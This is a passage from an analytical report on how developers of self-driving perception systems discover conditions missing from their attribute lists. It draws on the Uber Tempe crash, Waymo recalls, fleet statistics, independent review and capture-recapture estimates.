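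Models can also suggest failures to look for. In *GH-ESD*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) ask a large language model for conditions that might trouble a detector, such as a bicycle lying on the ground or a bicycle at night. A vision-language model also captions a sample of the images, and the language model infers further conditions from the captions. The vision-language model then scores how well each part of an image matches each condition, and the program keeps a condition only if errors become more likely as the score rises. A language model's training text probably mentioned prams, so the model can add knowledge that a team lacks. But Zhang and colleagues also use the language model's attributes to guide the captions, because unguided captions varied too much, and this narrows the step most likely to find something unexpected.

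Tests of such methods check whether they find groups that researchers have already identified, which is easier than finding real groups that nobody had listed. Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, used synthetic images to train models with planted blind spots, and checked which methods found them. Zhang and colleagues used real errors. They ran four object detectors and a segmentation model, which marks the outline of each object, on about 12,000 images. Three senior researchers studied the errors and defined 42 groups, and annotators spent 1,500 hours matching errors to the groups. For detection, the new method reached a precision of 0.73 among its ten highest-ranked results, against 0.63 for the baseline.

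The program does not start from the experts' groups, so 0.73 is evidence that software can recover a pattern its users have not described to it, but 0.73 is not the success rate for patterns that the experts missed. To restrict the evaluation to the 42 predefined groups, Zhang and colleagues replaced the model's prediction with the correct answer wherever an error fell outside them, which would have removed any group the experts had missed. The success rate for such groups is probably lower, because people define the groups they find easy to recognise.

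*CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) analyses networks that first predict concepts a person can understand, such as "dark skin" or "asymmetry" in a picture of a skin lesion, and then derive the diagnosis from those concepts. The method finds the concepts that most affect the wrong answers, groups the errors by the network's scores on those concepts, and names each group after the concepts its errors share. The paper reports better recovery of "well-known biases" than earlier methods. The explanation reflects how the network reached its answer, an advantage over captions from a separate model. But experts or another program must supply the concepts. If a pedestrian detector of this kind had a concept for visible legs and none for prams, the method might well group the missed women with prams and name the group "legs not visible". A team that trusted the name would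 collect pictures of people behind parked cars instead of women with prams.

People make the same kind of mistake when they name groups themselves. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023) reports a study in which people interpreted the output of slice discovery tools. The study found that a description can fit most of the images in a group even though the model does not do badly on all images that fit it. Different users also formed different hypotheses from the same group. The researchers suggest using this disagreement to consider a wider range of possible errors. This would also help with an attribute list, because each hypothesis is a candidate attribute.

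Grouping the detector's failures can reveal a missing attribute only if the data contain enough failures that share it. Suppose that one pedestrian in 500 has a pram, and that the detector misses half of these people and 2 percent of everybody else. Among 3,240 randomly chosen pedestrians, it would miss about three people with prams and 65 others, and three images are too few to form a convincing group. Among 50,000 pedestrians, it would miss about 50 people with prams and 1,000 others, and 50 similar images might well stand out. In the staged pictures everybody is empty-handed, so no grouping method could reveal the problem with prams, however large the sample.

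### Searching for data that expose defects

Engineers can look for failures instead of waiting for them. *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components* (Sahu and Carlan, 2024) borrows from software testing the idea that a good test case could reveal a defect, and proposes four steps. Engineers first choose a measure of data quality, such as coverage of label pairs, and state which defects it addresses. If the data fall short of the target value, they add more. They then measure the model's performance on the new data, and a drop means that these data expose weaknesses. Finally, they can repeat the steps with another measure.

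In one of Sahu and Carlan's two cases, a network marks railway tracks in images, and the test data contained 712 of the 714 possible pairs of labels (99.7 percent). Sahu and Carlan point out that people had chosen these labels by hand. The weather labels were sunny, rainy and cloudy, with none for fog. When they added synthetic fog to every test image, the network's score fell from 57.68 to 43.87 percent. The score is the overlap between the predicted and true areas divided by their combined area, averaged over the classes. In the other case, a network failed to recognise 3.33 percent of stop signs without synthetic snow and 32.6 percent with it.

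The railway case shows that a dataset can have almost full coverage and still omit an obvious condition. But neither the coverage figure nor the network revealed that fog was missing. Sahu and Carlan thought of it, as most people would, since fog is on the AMLAS list and almost any other list of weather conditions. A drop in performance is also weak evidence that a factor matters on real railways, because image networks often do worse on altered pictures. Adding random noise, for example, reduced the score to about 5 percent.

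One of their measures does depend on the network, because it records which combinations of neurons never become active on the test data. Synthetic pictures made to produce these missing combinations raised the share of missed stop signs to 98.33 percent. Nobody had to list the combinations in advance, so this comes closer to what Ryan and McDermid want. But a missing combination of neurons has no name, and a synthetic picture that produces it may resemble nothing on a road. Similarly, Sahu and Carlan say that engineers should check whether pictures altered to fool a network can occur in the ODD.

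They leave open which measures to choose. They write that their process is only as good as its measures, and that in practice developers use the measures they have tools or expertise for. The original objection therefore applies again to the choice of measures, which determines which defects the engineers can find.

### How a pram could reach the list

The pedestrian team could learn about prams from its detector if the data contain people with prams, someone has labelled these people as pedestrians (otherwise a miss doesn't count as an error), the detector misses them often enough to stand out, and someone looking at the misses recognises prams as the common feature. How the detector responds to these people is the only part of this process that doesn't depend on anybody's knowledge of prams, so it provides independent evidence that arguing about the list cannot. The people who wrote the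 list still influence the rest. They may have decided where and how to collect the images, they or their colleagues write the labelling instructions, and they interpret the failures.

The last step is the easiest to improve, by showing the failures to several people who did not write the list. The first step matters most, because the later steps have nothing to work on if the data contains no prams. A random sample of real traffic can include one by chance, but staged pictures, or clips chosen only to fill the cells of a taxonomy, mostly can't. Refinement therefore works best on data collected without using the list, and the most obvious source is the system's operation.

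Once the team has added prams to its list and collected pictures of them, it cannot use the old data to show that the list is complete, because the new attribute came from that data. The team needs a fresh random sample. If it examines 300 misses from that sample and none has a cause outside the list, it can say with 95 percent confidence that fewer than about 1 percent of such misses do. The examiners have to look for the cause of each miss, not just a cell that fits, since a woman with a pram at night also fits the cell for night. The figure holds only for the roads and hours sampled.

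## Does experience from operation close the gap?

Cars in service meet situations that nobody on the development team chose. Suppose the pedestrian detector goes into a fleet, and one evening a car brakes late for a woman pushing a pram. For this near miss to improve the attribute list, several things have to happen in order:

1. The car records the seconds around the hard braking.
2. An analyst picks the recording out of the day's logs.
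3. Engineers work out the cause and give it a name.
4. The team adds "objects carried or pushed" to its list, and the data requirements now call for prams.
5. The team collects the pictures, retrains the detector and tests it.
6. The new version goes out to the fleet, and the recorders keep running.

Recordings from operation can show the team attributes missing from its list, such as prams, because whatever kept prams off the list doesn't affect who crosses the road. But adding them to the list still depends on the team. If an analyst files an encounter with a pram under "late braking, dusk", the pram never reaches the list.

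ISO 21448, the standard on harm from cars in which nothing is broken, includes this loop. *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024) explains that engineers looking for the conditions that trigger hazardous behaviour can draw on field experience, such as accident data from a car's own recorders. The standard's 2019 version added a section on field monitoring, and *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) calls both monitoring and improvement during development essential.

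### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a street in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a modified Volvo, was driving itself at about 45 mph with one operator behind the wheel. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs, step by step, what the software computed.

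| Seconds before impact | Class assigned to the woman | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | other | standing still |
| 4.2 | vehicle | standing still |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | vehicle and other, alternating | standing still or along the next lane |
| 2.6 | bicycle | standing still |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the next lane |
| 1.5 | other | standing still, partly in the car's lane |
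| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane |

The software sorted objects into vehicles, pedestrians, bicycles and "other", and predicted each object's path from the typical goal of its class and the object's earlier positions. It assumed, for example, that the goal of a bicycle in a traffic lane was to travel along the lane. But whenever an object's class changed, the software discarded its earlier positions. It therefore treated a woman walking steadily across the road as a series of new objects, each either standing still or moving along a lane.

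The software assigned a goal to pedestrians only if they were near a crosswalk. It could still predict that a person would cross elsewhere if it had tracked and classified that person as a pedestrian throughout, but it never classified her as one. According to the NTSB, the design "did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians".

The software had an "other" class, but it treated everything in that class as stationary. Kaplan and Garrick's "other" category lets an analyst account for unknown scenarios. In a car, such a class helps only if the car drives more cautiously when it puts an object in that class.

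The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, but Uber had programmed a one-second delay before any hard braking to avoid reacting to false alarms. After the delay, the car could no longer avoid the crash within its braking limit, so it sounded an alert and began to slow gradually before hitting the pedestrian at 39 mph.

The missing assumption was only part of the cause. The NTSB named the operator's distraction by her phone as the probable cause, and Uber's inadequate risk assessment and oversight as contributing factors. An attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

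People at Uber also knew that pedestrians cross away from crosswalks. Operators trained for such crossings on a closed course with motorised dummies, and told investigators that they routinely encountered them on the road. The fleet had driven the route about 50,000 times. Operation had supplied this knowledge well before the crash, but the feedback loop failed after the recording step, so the knowledge reached the training course but not the path prediction.

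Uber had also reduced the staff who recorded events for the feedback loop. Until autumn 2017, a second person sat in the car with a laptop and noted unusual events. Uber then merged the two jobs and gave the driver a tablet that accepted only one or two touches while the car was moving. It is hard to judge how many reports were lost as a result, but the driver now had to record events as well as watch the road.

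After the crash, Uber's engineers changed the software so that it could predict a pedestrian crossing mid-block and keep an object's history when its class changed. In a simulation of the same crash, the new version recognised the woman 88 metres away and braked more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. This is good evidence that the engineers had repaired that fault. We can infer little from it about other omissions, because they designed the repair in response to this crash.

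### Robotaxi recalls

Robotaxis now produce far more experience of this kind. Waymo says in IBTimes UK's *Why Did Waymo Recall 3,800 Robotaxis?* that it provides more than half a million trips a week. When it finds a safety defect, it files a recall with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), even if the fix is only new software. These filings are Waymo's own account of events, but they include dates.

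On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car reached a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) records that the software detected water that might be impassable, slowed the car and drove on. The same day, Waymo stopped its cars from driving at times and places with a higher risk of flooding on faster roads. It recalled 3,791 vehicles and was still working on a permanent remedy when it filed the report. ABC7 News' *Waymo recalls over 3,500 vehicles after robotaxi entered flooded Texas road* reported that the flood was in San Antonio and that Waymo went on to review its other scenarios with flooded roads.

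The school-bus recall of December 2025, covering 3,067 vehicles, began with a software release. In the United States, drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. Waymo's cars did stop, but some then drove on too early. The software had a feature to keep the car from blocking buses and other priority vehicles, and after a release in August 2025 changed how the software predicted other road users, it sometimes concluded that the waiting car was in the bus's way. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces the loop:

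- *22 September:* field monitoring finds the first known case.
- *October:* engineers, analysing a rise in such events, identify the behaviour and write a correction.
- *30 October:* a safety committee decides to release it outside the normal schedule.
- *5 to 17 November:* the correction reaches all affected cars.

The process took 56 days from the first known case. In that time, the police wrote 12 citations for the behaviour, and no collisions occurred.

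School buses and floods would be on most lists of road conditions, and the software had detected the object in both cases. Waymo had underestimated the danger of water on a faster road and misjudged how a feature designed for one purpose would act after a change elsewhere. Both failures could have happened even if the dataset had every cell filled for "flooded road" and "school bus".

Another recall comes closer to an unlisted factor. In May 2026, a Waymo car stopped correctly at a junction where a police officer was directing traffic by hand. Crossing vehicles then hid the officer from the car's sensors. When the way ahead cleared, the car set off without permission and hit another vehicle. Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, a Vietnamese report on the filing, says that the software did not reliably retain a signal once the officer was out of sight. No single picture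 shows this condition, because it consists of what happened a few seconds earlier. Zendel and colleagues mostly set aside entries of this kind when they shortened their checklist for stereo vision.

### How long a surprise takes to arrive

A fleet can learn only from what it meets. If a factor turns up at random, on average once in D kilometres, and the fleet drives v kilometres a day, the average wait for the first encounter is D/v days. The chance that the fleet still hasn't met it after t days is

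e^(−vt/D)

This falls to 5 percent after about three times the average wait. For a fleet that drives 100,000 km a day:

| The factor occurs once per | Average wait | Wait for a 95% chance of meeting it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million km | 10 days | 30 days |
| 100 million km | 1,000 days | 3,000 days (8 years) |
| 10 billion km | 100,000 days (274 years) | 300,000 days (821 years) |

A fleet ten times as large would make every wait ten times shorter, but it would also encounter the factor more often before the repair is ready. If the repair takes 56 days, as it did for the school buses, and the factor occurs once per million kilometres, the smaller fleet encounters it another five or six times in that period and the larger fleet another 56 times.

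The formula assumes that encounters are spread evenly, which is often untrue. A fleet can go for months without meeting a condition and then meet it several times in a day. On 18 May 2026, seven Waymo cars drove into freeway lanes under construction around San Francisco, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026).

A wait of 274 years matters little for any single factor. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* points out that not every rare case is difficult. Even a factor that killed somebody at every encounter would add little risk if it occurred once per 10 billion kilometres. The problem is that there are many such factors.

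### Many rare factors

Phil Koopman argues in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* that the open road contains a huge number of rare events. Each is so unlikely that it is probably missing from the training data, but their combined risk is too large for developers to ignore. Statisticians call this kind of distribution heavy-tailed. Koopman compares the problem to estimating lottery payouts from a sample of a million Powerball tickets, which would probably not include a grand prize, the outcome people most want to know about.

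He also remarks that the chance of dying in a mile of driving is about the same as the chance of winning the grand prize with three tickets, which works out at one death per 97 million miles, or 157 million km. At that rate, 64 different factors that each occur once per 10 billion km and are always fatal would together match the whole death rate of ordinary driving. A fleet of the size above would meet one of the 64 about every four years, and fixing it would remove less than 2 percent of their combined death rate.

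The table below shows how the benefit of experience depends on the shape of the distribution. In each of the three environments, the fleet initially meets an unlisted factor once a day. The figures are the share of that rate that remains if the team lists and perfectly fixes each factor after encountering it once.

| Unlisted factors | Each occurs once per | Left after 100 days | Left after 1,000 days | Left after 10 years |
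|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 million km | about 0% | about 0% | about 0% |
| 1,000 | 100 million km | 90% | 37% | 3% |
| 100,000 | 10 billion km | 99.9% | 99% | 96% |

With ten factors, the loop of driving, failing and fixing closes the gap within weeks. With 100,000, ten years of perfect repairs hardly reduce the rate of surprises. Safe Autonomy's 2018 post *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* warned that a heavy tail could make it impossible to reach acceptable safety this way. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* adds that developers may be unable to afford to find enough of the unknown hazardous scenarios, even when all their evidence on known hazards looks good.

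Nobody has measured which of these environments a city street resembles. Waymo's recalls over flooded roads, school buses and roadworks do not count against Koopman, because a fleet meets frequent factors first, so its early recalls would concern ordinary conditions whatever the shape of the tail. Koopman also counts anything under-represented in the training data as an edge case, however common it is on the road. For example, his team found a perception system that had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training data included no rain or roadworks.

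Koopman thinks developers need to catch only enough cases for the remaining risk to be tolerable, which he expects to take at least a decade if it is possible at all. Until then, he wants cars to ask remote human staff for help. A car can do this only if its software recognises that a situation is unfamiliar, and he notes that learned systems tend to be overconfident in those situations.

### What a clean record proves

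Experience can also support a safety case when nothing goes wrong. Suppose a system has completed n independent trials without a failure, and the true probability of failure per trial is p. The chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the largest p that is still reasonably compatible with the record, set this chance to 5 percent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p, so

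p ≈ 3/n

This rule gave the bound of about 1 percent on the share of misses with an unlisted cause, when none of 300 misses had one. If a fleet drives 10 million km without a failure, the rule gives 95 percent confidence that failures occur less than about once every 3.3 million km.

Unlike a coverage figure, this bound doesn't depend on an attribute list. A crash caused by a pram would have ended the clean record even if nobody had listed prams. The bound therefore covers listed and unlisted factors together, though it doesn't help the team find any of them.

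To show with the same confidence that a fleet kills no more often than Koopman's one death per 157 million km, the fleet would have to drive 470 million km without a death, which takes nearly 13 years at 100,000 km a day. A single death would raise the required distance from 3 to about 4.7 times Koopman's 157 million km, and the time to about 20 years. Schneier on Security's *AI vs. Human Drivers* quotes a study that made a similar calculation and also arrived at hundreds of millions of miles.

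Uber's experience in Tempe shows that a clean record can be weak evidence of safety. In the 18 months before the crash, the company logged 37 crashes and incidents with its cars in autonomous mode, none of which involved a car striking a pedestrian. If no pedestrian was struck in any of the 50,000 trips on the route, the upper bound is 3/50,000, or one pedestrian struck in about 16,700 trips. The crash did not contradict this bound, which was far too loose to be reassuring. The record also reflected the software and human operators together, with two people in the car for much of the time, so it gave little information about the arrangement in use on the night of the crash.

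### A count that is always zero

ISO 21448 requires an estimate of remaining risk and suggests 16 methods for making it, according to *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023), a review of ways to generate test scenarios. Kaplan and Garrick had proposed a simpler method for their "other" category. They note that no scenario in this category has ever occurred at any plant, because analysts would have put it on the list if it had. They treat this as evidence like any other, and apply Bayes' theorem to a count of zero occurrences over all the years of experience.

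With a flat prior, meaning that every failure rate is equally plausible beforehand, Bayes' theorem gives a 95 percent bound of about 3/(n + 1), nearly the same as the rule above. The arithmetic is correct, but it relies on a count of zero in the "other" category, and that count would be zero however many surprises occurred, because each one moves to the list as soon as it happens.

After 100 days in the environment with 1,000 unlisted factors, the true rate of surprises is 30 times the rule's bound. The fleet has driven 10 million km and met about 100 surprises of about 95 types, all of which are now on the list. The "other" category therefore still has a count of zero, so the rule gives a bound of three surprises per 10 million km, or one every 33 days. But about 905 factors are still unlisted, and together they occur nine times every ten days.

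If one of the 905 factors had been chosen in advance, its absence so far would be evidence that it is rare. Its rate is probably below three occurrences per 10 million km, and in fact it is much lower. But this bound doesn't apply to the combined rate of all 905 factors, which were grouped together because they happen not to have occurred yet.

The rate at which the list grows is a better statistic. In the last ten of the 100 days, the team would have added about nine entries, which matches the true rate. To use a zero count properly, the team should freeze the list on a date fixed in advance and count everything it encounters from then on that the list lacks. If nothing turns up in the next 10 million km, the 3/n rule gives a valid bound. If the team chose the date afterwards, it could start just after the latest new entry, which would guarantee a zero count.

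Kaplan and Garrick were writing about reactors, where an accident that surprised everyone would be rare and widely known. The bookkeeping would make no difference if analysts had added nothing to the list for decades, but it determines the answer when operating a fleet adds entries every month.

### Types seen only once

The Good-Turing method, which estimated the unseen kinds of object in the pedestrian images, does the same for incidents. Suppose a fleet has logged 10,000 events, such as hard braking or a request for remote help, and engineers have sorted them by cause. Fifty causes appear exactly once. The estimated probability that the next event will have a cause not yet on record is

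50 / 10,000 = 0.5 percent

Taking one event out of the log at random shows why. Its cause will be absent from the other 9,999 events only if it is one of the 50 causes that appear once, and the chance of that is 50 in 10,000. The next event will be compared with 10,000 events instead of 9,999, so its chance of having a new cause is nearly the same. If cause i accounts for a share pᵢ of all events, the expected probability that the next event after n has a new cause is Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ. The expected number of causes seen once, divided by n, is Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹, which is almost identical.

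So about one event in 200 will have a new cause. If the 10,000 events came from a year of driving at 100,000 km a day, that is about one new cause every 730,000 km. A zero count in the "other" category could not have given this figure.

The method can also tell the three environments apart, although all of them start with one surprise a day. After 100 days, the fleet in the environment with ten factors has met each factor about ten times, and almost none has appeared only once. With 1,000 factors, about 90 of the 100 events have a cause that has appeared only once, so the estimate is 90 percent. With 100,000 factors, it is close to 100 percent. A team can therefore judge whether it faces a heavy tail by how often its surprises repeat.

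The estimate measures the share of events but not their severity, and a new cause may be far more or far less harmful than the old ones. Like a saturation curve, the estimate also depends on how finely the engineers sort events by cause.

### What the log misses

These calculations assume that the fleet discovers a factor the first time it meets it, but most encounters go unnoticed. Suppose the fleet meets a factor once per million kilometres, the detector fails in one encounter out of ten, and monitoring picks up half of those failures. The average wait for a discovery is then 200 days instead of ten, and by then the fleet will have met the factor 20 times on average. In Tempe, the cars had passed many people crossing mid-block without a collision.

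Engineers are similarly limited in what they can retrieve from the recordings. To build *WOD-E2E* (2025), a Waymo dataset of unusual driving situations, researchers ran an automated search over 6,391,012 miles of driving logs. The search selected 6,888 miles, or 0.1 percent, and human reviewers kept about 30 percent of that selection. Such a search finds rare events efficiently, but it could select only what met its criteria, so the other 99.9 percent could contain a factor that nobody had written a criterion for.

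Experience from operation also comes only after exposure to the hazard. The car that drove into the flood happened to be empty, and no child was hurt in the school-bus incidents. Koopman says of such outcomes that "getting lucky doesn't scale".

The environment also changes during operation. Suppose five new factors appear on the roads each year, as electric scooters once did, and each occurs once per 100 million km. A fleet that drives 36.5 million km a year would encounter each one 0.365 times a year on average. The number of unlisted factors would then level off at about 14 (5/0.365). At that point the fleet would discover about five factors a year, as many as appear, so the list would never be complete.

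Adding an entry to the list also doesn't guarantee that the model can handle it. Waymo had known about its trouble with freeway construction zones since April 2026, when six cars in Phoenix drove past signs closing a ramp. After the seven cases around San Francisco in May, it restricted freeway driving, updated the software in June and began to return to freeways on 25 June. Between 1 October and 6 November, eight more cars entered closed lanes, Tiền Phong reports. Waymo narrowed the cars' permitted scope on 6 November, but three more cars entered closed lanes three days later. California then barred the company's cars from its freeways, and Waymo suspended freeway driving in the rest of the country. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports a recall of all 4,488 vehicles. None of the 11 cases caused a collision or an injury, according to The Straits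 Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

The school-bus remedy is also in doubt. In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether it had worked, because "a majority of incidents occurred after" the date of the remedy, as quoted in Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*. Koopman suspects that when a system is trained end to end, from sensor input to driving, engineers may struggle to find the data that will remove an unwanted behavior, but he calls this speculation.

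Every repair also changes the system that the record describes. Before August 2025, Waymo's cars had the feature for priority vehicles and showed none of the school-bus behaviour, so a clean record from those months was correct but gave no warning. Strictly, the n in 3/n resets to zero with each release. A fleet that drives 100,000 km a day and receives new software every two months would never collect more than about 6 million km on one version, so its best bound would be one failure in 2 million km. Engineers can carry over some of the earlier record by arguing that a change was too small to matter, but they might well have argued the same about Waymo's change to how the software predicted other road users.

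## Does independent review find what the authors of a list missed?

A fleet learns about prams only by meeting them, but a reviewer could notice that they are missing before any car goes into service. This works only if the reviewer is independent of the people who wrote the list. A team can get independence in three ways:

- *A separate assessor* works in the same field as the authors but had no part in writing the list.
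- *A general list*, such as the checklist in a standard, comes from people who wrote it for many different systems.
- *An outside team* has different training from the authors, or different incentives.

### An assessor from the same field

IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, requires more independent assessment as the risk rises. Intertek (2026), a company that carries out such assessments, says that role separation and peer review within an organisation may be enough at the lower safety levels. The higher levels call for assessors who are independent of the development organisation. This is meant to guard against confirmation bias as well as technical errors.

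These rules concern who employs and manages the assessor. An assessor with a different employer has less reason to approve a list because a colleague wrote it. But if she studied the same subjects as the authors and has worked on similar cars, she will probably think of the same attributes. When two people omit mostly the same attributes, as in the earlier calculation, comparing their lists reveals few of the omissions.

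UL 4600 is a US standard for judging the safety cases of self-driving vehicles. Koopman, one of its main contributors, explains in Safe Autonomy's *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard* that it requires an independent assessor, who may work for the developer and mainly audits whether the safety case is complete and traceable. The substantive technical assessment is a self-assessment that draws on expertise within the development team. So the people who judge whether an attribute list makes technical sense may well be the people who wrote it.

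In *Sufficiency of training data*, Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson recommend generating verification data independently of the training data, and say an independent team can use it. But both datasets are based on the same model requirements. The independent team may therefore find mistakes in how the first team followed the attribute list, but it has no reason to look for attributes missing from the list.

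### Prompts and taxonomies

UL 4600 also includes long general lists. Each clause sets a requirement, followed by "prompt elements" that developers have to consider. In Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*, Koopman describes them as "Did you think of that?" questions. The prompts range from lightning striking a moving vehicle to black tyre treads on a freshly paved black road. The standard grades each one as mandatory, required, highly recommended or recommended. A panel of 31 experts approved the document after hundreds of comments. The panel's members came from car and technology companies, universities and the US Department of Transportation, as well as an insurer and a consumer group.

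Under UL 4600's prompts, a team may exclude snow from its ODD, as the SMIRK team did, but it must then argue that the exclusion does not create an unacceptable risk. In UL's (2023) example, the safety case still covers snow that was not forecast. The developers argue that the car can stop safely in its lane and give evidence that such snow will be rare where the car operates, and an assessor can dispute either point.

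ISO 34503 gives engineers a common taxonomy for describing an ODD. Its three main branches are scenery (such as types of road and junction), environmental conditions (such as weather and light) and dynamic elements (such as traffic). Engineers go through each branch and state which conditions the system is designed for. Companies that use the taxonomy can compare their ODDs, and an assessor can see whether a team has skipped a branch.

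If a team's list matches one of these documents, the assessor can conclude that the team has considered the factors in that document. That rules out many ordinary oversights, but not a factor that the document's writers also overlooked or one too specific for a general document. For example, a taxonomy that includes pedestrians probably won't list what each of them might be pushing. UL says that its prompt lists are not exhaustive and that its requirements are "necessary, but possibly not sufficient". *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) makes the broader criticism that the terminology of industry standards emphasises reducing the risk from specifically identified hazards, while a driverless car operates in an open world.

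The order of work also matters. If the team writes its own list before opening the standard, any relevant prompts in the standard that the list lacks are evidence of how much the team tends to miss.

Someone still has to judge whether the general list is good enough. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote templates for safety arguments about autonomous systems for the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory. They say a checklist could help identify typical requirements on learned components, but experts would have to review whether everything on it was relevant and whether it was sufficient.

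### Writing down the reasons for doubt

Bloomfield and colleagues also ask reviewers to organise such a review around looking for *defeaters*, which are reasons why a claim in the safety case might not hold. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe the claim is false, while an undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt it without showing that it is false.

Reviewers attach each defeater to the claim it affects, and the developers try to answer it with evidence. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), the method behind the templates, requires a systematic search for defeaters, and the finished safety case includes the ones that have been answered. According to *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), developers must mitigate any defeater that remains unanswered or present it as a residual doubt, which has to be accepted before anyone deploys the system.

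For the claim that the pedestrian team's list includes everything that matters, reviewers might write down these defeaters:

| Defeater | Kind | Possible answer |
|---|---|---|
| People push prams, and the list has no attribute for that | rebutting | Add the attribute and collect pictures |
| The same people wrote the list and planned the data | undercutting | Ask others to write a list without seeing this one |
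| The team staged all the pictures | undercutting | Photograph a random sample of real pedestrians |

A reviewer has to think of prams to write the first row, but only has to know how the team worked to write the other two. Answering those two may still uncover prams, because another group may list them or a random sample may contain some. Undercutting defeaters are therefore the more useful kind for finding unlisted factors.

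What a review finds depends on who takes part. Bloomfield and colleagues held two workshops with experts from their own company, the British defence ministry and its laboratory, and specialists in autonomous systems from the United States and Germany. These experts raised no defeater to the requirements argument that did not already appear somewhere in the overall case, which Bloomfield and colleagues take as some assurance that its structure is sound. It does give some assurance, but everyone they describe worked on defence, safety or autonomous systems, so the result is weaker evidence about doubts that would occur only to people outside those fields. They acknowledge that a reader who lacks confidence in the review panel may also lack confidence in the doubts it identified.

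One of the workshops' defeaters is that it is impossible to identify all hazardous events. The suggested mitigation is to use simulation to find possible accident sequences. Simulation can reveal unexpected combinations of things in the simulator but, as SMIRK's catalogue of pedestrians shows, it can reveal little about things the simulator doesn't include.

Gohar and Hunter (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases*, observe that people search for defeaters without a set structure, and offer seven broad categories to guide them. The taxonomy should help reviewers who would otherwise rely on memory, but it is also a list, drawn from doubts that people have already had.

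### Estimating what two lists both missed

If two groups write lists separately, an assessor can use the overlap between the lists to estimate how many items both groups missed. Biologists use the same calculation to estimate how many fish are in a lake. They catch some, mark and release them, then count how many marked fish turn up in a second catch.

Suppose group A lists 40 factors and group B lists 30, with 20 in common. Group A found 20 of B's 30 factors, or two thirds. If the two groups' omissions are independent, A should also have found about two thirds of all the factors there are. Since A found 40, the total is about

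(40 × 30) / 20 = 60

Together the groups named 40 + 30 − 20 = 50 different factors, so about ten of the estimated 60 are missing from both lists. This gives an assessor an estimate of how many factors are missing, but not what they are. The same calculation for the hospital teams, whose lists had about 17 percent in common, suggests that the two teams together found only about half of the possible failures.

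Suppose that 20 further factors exist that nobody in the field would think of. The true total is then 80, and 30 factors are missing from both lists. But neither group names any of these extra factors, so the counts of 40, 30 and 20 don't change, and the estimate stays at 60.

The estimate can fail even when no factor is invisible. Suppose instead that every group lists 30 obvious factors and has a one-in-five chance of listing each of 50 obscure ones. Each group then lists 30 + 10 = 40 factors on average, and two groups share the 30 obvious ones and about two of the obscure ones.

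| Situation | List A | List B | In common | Estimated total | True total | Missing from both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent omissions | 40 | 30 | 20 | 60 | 60 | 10 |
| 20 factors invisible to the field | 40 | 30 | 20 | 60 | 80 | 30 |
| 30 obvious and 50 obscure factors | 40 | 40 | 32 | 50 | 80 | 32 |

In the last row, the groups have named 48 factors and the estimated total is 50, so they would conclude that they had missed about two, when they have missed 32. The overlap is large because both groups found the easy factors, so it is not good evidence that few are missing.

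The estimate can also be too high. If one group knows about cameras and the other about how people behave in the street, their lists may have only ten factors in common. The estimate is then 40 × 30 / 10 = 120, which may be much too high. For a safety case, an overestimate is better than an underestimate because it leads people to keep looking. When the groups are alike, the estimate should be read as a minimum.

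### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

The estimate assumes that people who work separately make mistakes independently. Software engineers once hoped to build very reliable systems on the same assumption. Several teams would write programs for the same task, the programs would run side by side, and the system would use the majority output. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether programs written separately also fail independently.

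Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine wrote 27 programs from one specification, each to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass 200 tests before Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on the same million random inputs and compared the results with those of a program they trusted.

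Of the 27 programs, 23 were right on more than 99.9 percent of the inputs, and six of those never failed. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of them. *Reliability via N-version programming?* (The Shape of Code, 2026) calculates that if failures had been independent, at least two programs would have failed together on about 127 inputs. The difference is about 100 standard deviations, far too large to be chance.

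Some of the shared faults were omissions. A program can check whether three points lie on a straight line by computing the angle at one of them, which is 0 or 180 degrees if they do. More than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. Knight and Leveson attribute this to a weak grasp of geometry and an incomplete analysis of the cases, not to the specification. Factors go missing from attribute lists in the same way. In Knight and Leveson's preliminary analysis, all the shared faults involved programs from both universities, and the program by the most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with others.

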